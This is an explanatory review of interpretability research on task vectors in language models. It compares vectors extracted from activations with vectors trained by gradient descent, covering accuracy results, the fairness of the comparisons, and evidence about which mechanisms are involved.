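# Task vectors trained by gradient descent and task vectors extracted from activations: what each shows about a language model

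## What a task vector is and the two ways to obtain one

A task vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model perform a task when an experimenter puts it into the model's internal state, even though the prompt contains no examples of the task. For instance, a model given only "happy →" is unlikely to continue with "sad", but it usually will if the prompt starts with a few pairs of opposites, as in "hot → cold, big → small, happy →". Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model performs a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. When an experimenter adds a task vector for opposites partway through the computation, the model continues "happy →" with "sad" without the examples.

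There are two ways to obtain such a vector. One is to run the model on prompts that contain examples and record all or part of its internal state. The other is to start from arbitrary numbers and adjust them by gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, until the model gives opposites. Even if both vectors work, only the first comes from the model's own processing of examples. The second comes from a search for whatever raises the score, and researchers disagree about whether it reveals how the model represents the task or only that some input produces the right answers.

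### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

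Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a way of looking at this computation that most work on task vectors takes for granted. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts with the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its own output to it. For one token at layer l:

h(l) = h(l−1) + Σₖ a(l,k) + m(l)

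Here h is the activation, a(l,k) is the output of the k-th attention head in the layer, and m(l) is the output of a small network that works on each position separately.

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones. It multiplies the activation at each of them by a value matrix W_V, takes the weighted sum, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the stream. The attention weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the product W_O W_V, called the head's value-output or OV circuit, determines what it writes given those weights. Since all heads write into the same space, a researcher can sum the outputs of heads from different layers and get a vector of the right shape to put back into the stream.

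After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final token's activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model outputs "sad" if that token has the highest logit.

Injecting a vector means adding it to an activation at a chosen layer and position, or replacing that activation with it. The vector then stays in the residual stream's sum unless a later layer cancels it, so every later layer can respond to it.

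### Extracting a vector from activations

The name comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They wanted to know whether a model compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector early on and then applies that vector to the query. Their procedure forces the computation to go through a single vector.

Hendel and colleagues first give the model a prompt with examples that ends in a dummy query, say "plum →", and record the activation of the final arrow after the first L layers. They use a dummy query because the arrow's activation already contains information about the word before it, so if that word were the real query, the recorded vector might carry part of the answer. They then run the model on a fresh prompt that holds only the real query and an arrow, replace the arrow's activation at layer L with the recorded one, and let the remaining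 layers run. Those layers can still attend to the query word, but any information from the examples has to reach them through the recorded vector. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying the layers in turn on a development set, and the best choice was a similar intermediate layer in all the models.

The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual recall, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached only 10–20% on the query alone. For antonyms, LLaMA 13B was right 19% of the time on the query alone, 74% with the vector and 80% with the examples in the prompt. Results varied a good deal by task. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was 26% with the vector and 76% with the examples.

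Hendel and colleagues also tested conflicting tasks by leaving the examples of one task in the prompt and injecting the vector of another. When the answer in the examples was the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples used the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The activation at the final token can therefore override the examples late in the computation.

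Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write the same construction as a subtraction:

θ = h(with examples) − h(without examples)

Both activations come from the last token at layer l, and the second is the one the real query produces by itself. Adding θ to the second activation gives the first, so this is equivalent to Hendel's substitution. The subtraction makes it clearer that θ is meant to represent what the examples contributed. θ does this only roughly, because the two prompts end in different queries and the difference also contains whatever distinguishes "plum" from "happy".

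In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last-token activation over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The model then produced antonyms 24.3% of the time with no examples in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the whole activation held much information besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task.

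Their method has more steps. For each attention head they compute its mean output ā at the last token, over prompts that demonstrate the task properly. Next they take prompts in which they have shuffled the answers, so that "hot" may stand next to "small" and the examples no longer demonstrate anything. They run the model on such a prompt, replace the output of one head with its ā, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer rises:

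effect of a head = p(correct answer, with that head's output set to ā) − p(correct answer)

They average this effect over prompts and over all their tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J they kept ten heads out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of the mean outputs of those heads:

v = Σ ā, over the selected heads

The ranking pools all tasks, so the same ten heads are used for antonyms and capital cities, and only their mean outputs differ between the tasks.

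Todd and colleagues add v to the last token about a third of the way through the model's layers. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding averages of the whole activation at the same depth raised it to only 9.5%. Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8% with v. These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples, so they measure how much of its in-context ability the vector recovers and overstate its raw accuracy. On that measure, the antonym vector scored 48.2% in GPT-J. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

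It may seem odd that one addition can stand in for a set of examples. Part of the explanation is algebra. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split a head's attention into the part that falls on the examples and the part that falls on everything else. The head's output is then exactly

u = w·u′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that goes elsewhere, and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. So the examples do two things to a head: they shrink its ordinary output and they add something to it. An injected vector can supply the second effect. It cannot rescale anything, and both w and b depend to some extent on the query. Xiong and colleagues find that w and b are fairly stable across queries of the same task, which helps to explain why fixed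 vectors work on simple tasks. They also find that fixed vectors fall short where the answer depends on several steps of reasoning over the query.

This leaves open what an extracted vector is. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which would make it simpler than an abstract rule.

### Training a vector by gradient descent

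Yang and colleagues leave out the recording step altogether. They pick a layer and a token position, usually the last, and put a vector θ there whose numbers are free to change. For antonyms, one step of training goes as follows. The model receives "happy →" with no examples, the current θ goes into the stream at the chosen place, and the later layers turn the result into a probability for "sad". The loss is

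loss(θ) = −log p(y | x, θ)

with x the query and y the correct answer. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred about 4.6. Backpropagation then works out, for each number in θ, which way to move it so that the loss falls, and the optimiser moves all of them a little. The same happens for the next word, and so on through the training set. Every weight in the model stays fixed. Adjustments that help only with "happy" tend to cancel out over many words, and what helps with opposites in general accumulates.

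Yang and colleagues also train several vectors at once, for several layers or positions. For answers longer than one token, they average the log-probabilities over the tokens. In their comparisons, the trained vectors outperformed both kinds of extracted vector at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

The loss includes no activation from a prompt with examples, and this matters most for the dispute. The worked pairs serve as training data instead, so the correct answers influence θ through the gradient and the model never has to infer the task from a prompt. Extraction also uses correct answers, which Hendel and colleagues use to choose a layer and Todd and colleagues use to rank heads. But those choices select among activations and head outputs that the model has already produced on real prompts. Gradient descent can move θ anywhere in a space of several thousand dimensions, including to places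 that no prompt would lead to.

The idea of training an input to a fixed model is older than the task vector. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, applied it to the very bottom of the model. A text prompt becomes a series of embeddings, one for each token. They put p extra vectors in front of that series and train them, so that the model receives

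[P; X]

where X holds the embeddings of the actual input and P holds the trained vectors. P is a soft prompt. Its rows occupy the places of words but need not match the embedding of any word. For the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five such vectors comes to 20,480 numbers. The objective is again the probability of the correct output, and only P changes.

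An attention head compares the current position with a key vector from each earlier position to determine how much of that position's value vector to collect. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) put a few "virtual tokens" before the text and trained their keys and values at every layer. This prefix is more flexible than a soft prompt because it acts on each layer directly, whereas a soft prompt affects the upper layers only through the lower ones. Training these keys and values directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used a large feedforward network to compute them from a smaller trained matrix, and kept only the finished prefix after training.

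Soft prompts and prefixes differ from a trained task vector mainly in where the trained parameters are. A soft prompt or prefix adds positions to the text, and the real tokens have to attend to them. A trained vector changes the activation of a token that is already there. In all three methods the model is frozen and the loss depends only on its output, so a doubt about what trained vectors show usually applies to soft prompts as well. Hendel and colleagues note that soft prompts and their extracted task vectors both adapt a fixed model to a task, but the model computes the task vector in its ordinary forward pass, while a soft prompt needs training.

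### Two misleading names

People use the term "in-context vector" for both trained and extracted task vectors. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for a kind of extracted vector. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) make one for tasks such as antonyms without gradient descent on the task. They write pairs of short texts, one with a word followed by its opposite and the other with the same word followed by a random string. They record the model's activations on both texts, take the difference within each pair, and keep the principal direction, which is roughly the direction the differences have most in common. They then add it to every token at every layer, with an adjustable strength.

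In-context vectors are sensitive to the format of the pairs. On a capitalisation task, Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 28.8% by itself, 25.9% with an in-context vector from pairs in the original format, and 66.5% with one from pairs in a revised format. With the function vector, it scored 97.1%. Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors did better than function vectors when the aim was a broad shift in style, such as making toxic sentences polite. In-context vectors therefore belong to the wider class of steering vectors, which people add to activations to shift a model's behaviour and which also includes task vectors.

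Later "learnable" in-context vectors are trained ones. Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, worked with a model that answers questions about images and trained one vector v and one scaling factor for each layer. Their loss has two parts:

loss = KL(output with 32 examples ‖ output with the vectors) + λ·(−log p of the correct answer)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term therefore trains the vectors to reproduce the answers the model gives with 32 examples in the prompt, including its mistakes. This ties the vectors more closely to in-context learning than a loss on correct answers would. But the term constrains only the output distribution, so the activations that produce it can differ from those the examples produce.

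*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) had already used the term "task vector" for the weights of a model after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding that difference to the original weights gives back the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term for activations because the motivation was similar. The two objects have little else in common, since one changes the model's weights and the other changes only the activations passing through it. Here "task vector" always means the kind that changes activations.

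### What a working vector is evidence for

An experimenter can test whether a task vector produces a behaviour by injecting the vector and counting correct answers. The test is the same however the vector was obtained, and Hendel's, Todd's and Yang's vectors all succeed on it to a considerable degree.

The second claim is that the model itself forms and uses this vector when nobody intervenes. For antonyms, this would mean that a model reading "hot → cold, big → small, happy →" computes this vector, or one close to it, and that its answer depends on it. A successful injection does not establish this, because the layers above the injection point will process any vector of the right dimension, and more than one may produce "sad".

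Extracting a vector from activations establishes half of the second claim, that the model forms the vector, because the activations Hendel and colleagues recorded occurred in the model on real prompts. Showing that the model normally relies on the vector takes further evidence, and the experiment with conflicting examples supplies some of that evidence. Todd and colleagues emphasize the advantage of extraction. They write that earlier methods, including soft prompts, created task representations and added them to models, whereas function vectors "already exist" inside the model. Training a vector does not by itself show that the model forms it or relies on it. Yang and colleagues nonetheless present their trained vectors as a way to study the mechanism of in-context learning, which requires more than showing that the vectors work.

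## How much better trained vectors perform, and why some advantage is guaranteed

Trained vectors attracted attention mainly because they work much better than extracted ones. The main evidence is a comparison that Yang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks. Three tasks ask for a single word or letter: a country's capital, a word's antonym, or a word's first letter in upper case. The other four use classification datasets, in which the model labels the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), the kind of answer a question calls for (TREC), or whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE).

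For antonyms, they trained on 240 words and set aside another 160 for validation and 400 for the test. They trained for at most ten epochs, or rounds, each using 100 randomly chosen words. They stopped earlier if validation accuracy went two epochs without improving, and kept the vector that scored best. The optimiser was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. They extracted the other two vectors, Hendel's difference of activations and a function vector, from prompts with eight examples. For the function vector they used 100 attention heads, whereas Todd used ten in GPT-J.

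In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they added each vector to the last token at layer 16. On average over the seven tasks, the trained vector reached 83.5%, the difference of activations 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%. Eight examples in the prompt gave just under 80%, so the trained vector did better than the examples it was supposed to replace. They then changed where the vectors went, with these results:

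| Where the vector goes | Trained | Difference of activations | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 83.5% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 78.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 86.4% | 18.0% | 31.9% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 82.4% | 19.2% | 6.1% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 51.4% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight examples in the prompt | 84.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% |

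(For the last token at every fourth layer, the paper gives 82.4% in one place and 86.4% in another. Nothing here depends on the difference.)

The gap is widest at the fourth token, where extracted vectors were unlikely to work. The model produces its answer at the last token, so an activation from an earlier token may not contain the task, whereas training can find a vector that affects the last token through attention. The settings with several layers also put function vectors at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues added a full copy of the same vector at every chosen layer. The result with examples in the prompt seems more informative. Adding either extracted vector to the examples lowered accuracy, while adding the trained vector raised it by about five points.

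Other models showed much the same gap. In Llama 2 7B, the trained vector scored 82.5% and the better extracted vector scored 51.8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 78.7% and 42.6%. Trained vectors don't always beat examples in the prompt, though. They scored 78.2% against 81.9% for prompting in Llama 3 70B, and 75.6% against 85.4% in Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen was also more sensitive to position, with only 36.0% at the fourth token.

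Another test used answers longer than a word. Its questions offer a small reward now or a larger one later, such as one film today or two next week, and the vector should make the model choose the immediate reward. ChatGPT-5 rated the answers from 0 to 10. The trained vector scored higher than both extracted vectors and higher than examples in the prompt. The test is still close to a two-way choice, because ChatGPT-5 was told to give 10 for the short-sighted option and 0 for the far-sighted one. An irrelevant answer also gets 0, so a low score can mean either that the vector failed to change the choice or that it made the answer irrelevant.

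### Why a lower training loss is no discovery

Let L(θ) be the average training loss when the vector θ goes in at the last token of layer 16, and let e be an extracted vector for the same place. In Llama 3.1 8B, θ can be any list of 4,096 numbers, and e is one such list. It follows that

min L(θ) ≤ L(e)

where the minimum runs over all θ. The best vector cannot have a higher training loss than the extracted one, because the extracted one is among the candidates. So is the zero vector, which means that the best vector cannot do worse than no vector either. Neither fact depends on how the model represents antonyms. Both would hold in a model that had no representation of antonyms at all, and for a task that somebody made up by pairing words at random.

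Gradient descent does not always find the minimum, and with many nonlinear layers above the injection point, it can settle on a vector that is worse than e. Starting the search at e and keeping the best vector found ensures that the training loss is no higher than e's. With 4,096 adjustable numbers and only 240 training words, a vector can also easily fit peculiarities of those words.

The inequality does not apply to accuracy on new words. For example, in the setting with many layers and positions, training adjusts about forty vectors at once, or some 160,000 numbers. It could leave all of them at zero except the vector for the last token at layer 16, so the lowest possible training loss is no higher than it was for the single vector. Yet test accuracy was 51.4%, down from 83.5% with the single vector, and it was between 45% and 53% in every other model.

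Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on the three simplest tasks. An average of 51% over seven tasks is about what one would expect if those three failed almost completely and the other four still worked. But overfitting may not be the only cause. The prompts for the three tasks consist of a word or name followed by "Answer:", so the last five tokens usually include the query, and adding vectors to those tokens at the lowest layers may have made the query unrecognisable.

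Trained vectors' better accuracy on new words is still weak evidence. The researchers kept the vector with the best accuracy on 160 validation words. If e had been one of the candidates, this rule would rarely have picked a vector that did much worse than e on the test, since validation and test words are of the same kind. Some advantage on new items of the same task is therefore also close to guaranteed, provided the search is run sensibly and there is enough validation data. Neither the size of the advantage nor the best vector's accuracy is guaranteed.

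That level does carry information. Every query gets the same antonym vector, so the vector cannot contain the answers for words outside the training set, which have to come from the query and the model's weights. If the vector works on new words, the layers after the injection point can turn one constant input into a general operation on words. There might have been no single vector that made them do this.

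High accuracy on classification shows less, because much of it can come from getting the model to answer with one of the labels. Without a vector or examples, Llama 3 70B averaged 2.5% over the seven tasks, so it scored at most 18% on any one of them. A model of that size can surely tell a good review from a bad one, so its low score on sentiment must come mostly from answering with words other than the labels. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing only the scores of the permitted labels. Measured this way, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B classifies 86.8% of SST-2 correctly without a vector or examples. If the model could answer with any word, a vector that only raised the two labels above other words would look very effective.

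Transferring to a different task is harder than handling new items from the same task, and trained vectors mostly fail to do so when the two tasks have different labels.

### How fair the comparison is

The most obvious imbalance is in the amount of data. For antonyms, training and validation used 400 labelled words, while a difference of activations came from a prompt with eight examples. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because a prompt can hold more than eight examples. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on eight classification tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% with ten examples and 85.0% with fifty.

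Yang and colleagues used a large number of labelled pairs to build the function vector, since they averaged the head outputs over one prompt for every test item, each with its own random examples. More labels also do little for extraction. When Kwon and colleagues gave each method 256 labelled items instead of 32, Hendel's vector went from 70.8% to 72.3% and the function vector from 66.8% to 67.0%. A few dozen labels are nearly enough to choose a layer or a set of heads. Correcting the imbalance in data would therefore probably not close a gap of 46 points.

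Layer 16 may also be a poor layer for extracted vectors. Todd added function vectors about a third of the way through the model, which would be layer 10 or 11 here. Trained vectors did better at every layer in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which partly addresses this concern. Extracted vectors lost most of their effect in the later layers, while the effect of trained vectors declined more gradually. But each of those results is an average over seven tasks at one layer, and the best layer for antonyms may not be the best for sentiment.

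Kwon and colleagues chose the layer separately for each task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hendel's vector then scored 70.8%, compared with 63.5% for the model alone and 82.7% with thirty examples in the prompt. The vector therefore provided well under half of the benefit of the examples. These figures are not directly comparable with the 37.8%, because the scoring and most of the tasks differ, but they suggest that the choice of layer does not fully explain the extracted vector's poor performance.

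A more basic problem is that trained vectors are optimized for correct answers, which is nearly what the test measures. An extracted vector is meant to stand in for the examples in the prompt. A perfect one would reproduce what the model does with those examples, including its mistakes, so it could never beat prompting. A trained vector that scores 83.5% when prompting scores just under 80% must be producing different answers on some items. These differences improve accuracy, but they are a reason for caution when using the vector to study what the examples do inside the model.

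Kwon and colleagues propose a measure that fits the second purpose better, the KL divergence between the model's output with the examples in the prompt and its output with the vector. The measure needs no labels for the test items, and a vector trained on correct answers has no guaranteed advantage on it. Across four existing methods, a smaller divergence usually went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value. So the two purposes overlap a good deal, at least among vectors that start from the model's activations.

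### Methods between extraction and training

Training also sets a vector's length. A vector that points in a useful direction may be too short to have much effect, or so long that it overwhelms the query. Yang and colleagues did not adjust the length of their extracted vectors. *Implicit In-context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much this lowers performance. Its method, I2CL, extracts the vectors and trains only the proportions in which to add them.

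I2CL runs the model on each example separately and averages two outputs at the last token of every layer: that of the attention heads together, ā, and that of the feedforward network, m̄. When a new query comes in, these averages join the query's own outputs a and m:

h(l) = h(l−1) + (λ₁·ā + β₁·a) + (λ₂·m̄ + β₂·m)

With both λs at 0 and both βs at 1, this is the ordinary model. Gradient descent fits the four scalars in each layer, 128 in total for Llama 2 7B, to the same few examples used to compute the averages. Across nine classification tasks, the model scored 58.1% by itself, 66.2% with Hendel's vector, 75.1% with I2CL and 76.4% with the examples in the prompt. When random noise replaced the averages, accuracy fell to 34.6%. The extracted content evidently matters, but this control is less decisive than it looks. If gradient descent had fully adapted the scalars to the noise, it could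 have removed the noise by setting the λs to 0, which would have brought accuracy back to about 58%.

Kwon and colleagues tested I2CL, which adds scaled vectors taken from the model's own activations, with both default and trained scalars. In Llama 2 13B, training the 160 scalars raised average accuracy from 60.4% to 80.5%, close to the 83.0% reached with thirty examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, training raised accuracy only from 66.4% to 71.8%. Training the scalars can change the direction of the vectors' sum as well as its size, because it changes their proportions. Still, untuned scale probably accounts for part of the gap between trained and extracted vectors.

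Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, start from the function vector and replace the selection of heads with a weight for every head:

v(l) = Σₖ w(l,k)·ā(l,k)

The ā(l,k) are the mean head outputs from Todd's method. Each layer receives a vector made from its own heads. In GPT-J, gradient descent fits 448 weights, one for each head, on 10,000 samples per task, using the usual loss on the correct answer. On the antonym task with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 2.3% by itself, 29.6% with Hendel's vector, 35.2% with the function vector and 53.5% with the learned weights.

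Across 15 tasks, each tested with zero and with five examples in the prompt, the learned weights scored highest in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was extracting the place name from a sentence with no examples, where the function vector scored 37.9% and the learned weights 27.3%. The inequality above does not rule out such a result, even for the training loss, because a function vector adds the outputs of heads from several layers at a single layer, while the learned version keeps each head's output in its own layer.

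Saglam and colleagues describe their weights as an approximation of those the model itself uses for the task. Their loss rewards only correct answers, so it does not test this. The weights ranged from about −3 to 3, and heatmaps of them showed no meaningful pattern. A negative weight subtracts what a head normally adds, so the model may never produce the resulting vector itself, even though every component comes from the model.

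*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "optimisation" for two methods that involve no training on the model's answers. Both use state vectors, each of which is the collection of attention outputs at an arrow over the first several layers. "Inner optimisation" averages the state vectors from the arrows of successive examples. "Momentum optimisation" takes the difference between each state vector and the one before it, treats the differences as if they were gradients, and adds a running combination of them to the average.

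The procedure is based on an analogy with gradient descent. Without the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, the examples' contribution to attention has the same algebraic form as a gradient update to a weight matrix. But the procedure doesn't use a loss on the model's answers, and it uses labels only to choose how many layers to include. Averaging alone improved accuracy without examples by 10.2% in Llama 2 7B over six tasks, which suggests that much of a single extracted vector is noise from its prompt.

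Yang and colleagues compared their trained vectors with I2CL and state vectors on SST-2 in Llama 2 7B. The trained vector did better at every layer and took 58 seconds, compared with 66 and 91. However, they injected each method's vectors at one layer at a time, and I2CL and state vectors are designed for many layers at once.

These methods differ in how many numbers they fit to the correct answers:

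| Method | What comes from the model's activations | Numbers fitted to correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hendel's task vector | The last token's whole activation | None; labels choose the layer |
| State vector | Attention outputs in the early layers | None; labels choose the depth |
| Function vector | Mean outputs of selected heads | None; labels choose the heads and the layer |
| I2CL | Mean attention and feedforward outputs | 128 in Llama 2 7B |
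| Learned head weights | Mean outputs of all heads | 448 in GPT-J |
| Trained vector | Nothing | 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B |

Whether a vector counts as trained or extracted is thus a matter of degree. Even Todd's choice of ten heads is a crude fit to the output, since it in effect gives each head a weight of 0 or 1 according to its effect on the correct answer. Each additional number fitted to the correct answers widens the range of vectors a method can produce, so the activations constrain the result less. When every number in the vector is trained, the method is a small-scale form of fine-tuning. On SST-2, a trained vector at the lowest layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.9%. LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights, scored 91.6% with twice as many trained numbers.

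What matters is the number of parameters fitted to the answers, and not the number of parameters as such. The method that Kwon and colleagues themselves propose fits a matrix W of almost 17 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and it still belongs with extraction. At the last layer, W predicts the change that examples would make from the activation the model has without them:

W·h(without examples) ≈ h(with examples) − h(without examples)

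They fit W by linear regression on 256 queries without labels, so correct answers appear only in the prompt's thirty examples. This scored 75.5% on the eight tasks, nearly five points above Hendel's vector. A single constant vector at the same layer, the average of the differences on the right-hand side, scored 55.7%, which is lower than the model's score with no vector. Unlike the constant, the matrix can give each query a different vector, so extra flexibility alone added a good deal of accuracy, with the model's own activations still as the target.

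## The case that trained vectors reveal how a model handles tasks

Yang and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that gradient descent can move a vector far from anything the model produces on real prompts, though this may seem a drawback for studying the model. In their view, the prompts and the selection procedure limit the quality of an extracted vector. If the examples in a prompt convey the task badly, the recorded activation will too. Researchers choose the heads for a function vector by testing them one at a time, which misses heads that matter only in combination. When an extracted vector has a weak effect, a researcher can't tell whether the later layers make little use of task vectors or this particular vector was poor.

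Training largely removes that doubt. The gradient reaches the injection point through all the later layers, so each step moves the vector in a direction those layers respond to. This should produce a cleaner signal that a researcher can follow through the model. For instance, extracted vectors fail in the last layers, but trained vectors do better there. Those layers can therefore make some use of a task vector, and the failure was at least partly due to the extracted vectors.

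This argument supports the modest claim that trained vectors show how the later layers turn a task signal into answers. The experiments by Yang and colleagues support that claim better than their larger claim about the mechanism of in-context learning.

### How attention heads use the vector

Suppose θ goes into the last token's activation just before layer l. A head that gives a share c of its attention to the last token then adds an extra term to its output, which is, apart from normalisation,

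c · W_O W_V θ

The residual stream carries θ upwards, so heads in all later layers add terms of this kind. Yang and colleagues drop the attention shares and sum the rest:

θ_OV = Σ W_O W_V θ, over all heads from layer l onwards

They rescaled this sum to the length of θ and injected it in place of θ. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored much of the gain in accuracy. They also added θ to the final layer's activation, to represent the part of θ that reaches the final layer without passing through an attention head, but leaving this out made almost no difference.

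The experiment tests whether θ_OV works as a task vector. It is less direct evidence of how θ works, because the heads' contributions enter together at the injection point and pass through the same layers again. Normally, each contribution enters at its own layer. Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's contributions at that layer, which is closer to the normal order, but this recovered less accuracy. They think this is because activations differ in scale between layers, which makes it hard to give each contribution the right length. That is plausible, but the evidence still comes from the less realistic of the two simulations.

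The reconstruction also worked in only four of the seven other models. It failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B, although trained vectors work well in all three. In those models, the vectors must work in some way that the sum does not capture.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on the feedforward networks by passing θ through each of them and summing the outputs. This sum recovered far less than the heads' sum, and adding it to the heads' sum brought no improvement. But a feedforward network is nonlinear, so its response to θ alone may differ a lot from its response to θ plus an ordinary activation. The test therefore does not rule out an important role for these networks.

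In another experiment, they removed heads. They scored each head after the injection point by

score = |a| · |∂p/∂a|

where a is the head's output at the last token with the vector in place, and p is the probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how much p depends on that output. Setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero lowered accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10%, and this held in all eight models.

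This ranking measures which heads the correct answer depends on while the vector is present. The researchers picked the heads for their influence on p, so some difference from random heads was expected. Random heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, a common pattern in heads that are doing little. A head may also score highly because the model needs it to answer the query, however the task is specified. Since the heads were ranked with the vector in place, the ranking can't show whether the same heads matter when the prompt contains examples.

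The top heads were most common just after the injection point and, in some models, also near the last layers. They attended more to the final tokens than random heads did. This is partly a result of the design, because θ is injected at the last token and a head can read it only by attending there.

Yang and colleagues compare the accuracy of trained and extracted vectors, but not their directions or the pathways through which they affect the model's output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, make these comparisons for steering vectors that change whether a chat model refuses a request. They extracted one vector by subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on another. They trained two others, one to make the desired responses likely and one to make them more likely than contrasting responses. They applied all three at the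 same layer, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

For each vector, Cheng and colleagues estimated how much every connection between components above that layer contributed to the effect. They then looked for a small set of connections (a circuit) that kept at least 85% of the effect when all other connections had the values they take without the vector. Roughly a tenth of the connections were enough for the extracted vector, and the trained vectors needed similar numbers. When two vectors' circuits differed in size, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. One vector's circuit also carried most of another vector's effect, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

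The vectors themselves were not very similar. Their cosine similarity was between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

For the modest claim, this is better evidence than the head experiments by Yang and colleagues. It shows, for one behaviour, that findings about a trained vector's route through the model can also hold for an extracted vector. Cheng and colleagues also tested the role of the OV circuits more directly by freezing all attention weights at the values they have without the vector, so that the vector could change what the heads output but not which tokens they attend to. The vector's effect fell by only 8.83% across three models.

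Both kinds of vector are injected from outside the model, though. Anything injected at that layer may affect refusal through the shared circuit, and the model may use a different circuit when it infers a task from examples.

The details of training can also change the mechanism. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares vectors added only to the prompt with vectors added to every token, including the model's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the first kind left attention patterns largely unchanged, while the second kind made several heads almost stop attending to the content of the instruction. Cosine similarities between the two kinds were below 0.25. A researcher who studied only the second kind might well conclude that steering works by redirecting attention.

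### From the injection point to the answer

Yang and colleagues next followed the vector's effect up to the last layer, using film reviews from SST-2. At each layer, they applied the unembedding to the last token's activation, as if the model ended there. They measured how often this gave the right label, how far that label's logit was above the wrong label's, and how closely the activation aligned with the two labels' unembedding vectors.

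When the prompt contains examples, these measures rise from a certain depth onwards. Inserting a trained vector moved the activations of prompts without examples towards the same pattern. The change appeared several layers later when the vector was inserted at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, and immediately when it was inserted at layer 24. Yang and colleagues conclude that their vectors "capture the essence of ICL" (in-context learning).

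Some resemblance is unavoidable by the last layer, because the measures cover only the label words and any vector that makes the model answer "positive" has to raise that word's logit by then. Yang and colleagues found a more interesting resemblance in the timing. When they moved the injection point up two layers at a time, the effect changed from delayed to immediate between layers 18 and 20, which is also about where activations with examples start to differ from those without. This suggests that the layers around this depth begin to favour the label words, whether the task came from examples or from a vector. It is probably their best evidence that examples and vectors share some mechanisms, although three measurements on one task describe very little of a 4,096-dimensional activation.

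They then asked whether a single matrix W could describe what all the layers after the injection point do to the vector:

θW ≈ h(last layer, with θ) − h(last layer, without θ)

If the same θ went into every prompt, the data would show the effect of only one direction. They therefore added different random noise to θ for each prompt, half as long as θ itself, and fitted W to the results. If W is accurate, the vector raises a label's logit by θ·(Wu), where u is the label's unembedding vector. So a vector that points along Wu should favour that label. To test this, they built a substitute

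θ′ = W·u(positive) + W·u(negative)

and injected it at the length of the original. It matched the trained vector's accuracy at most layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the other models gave similar results with exceptions at certain layers.

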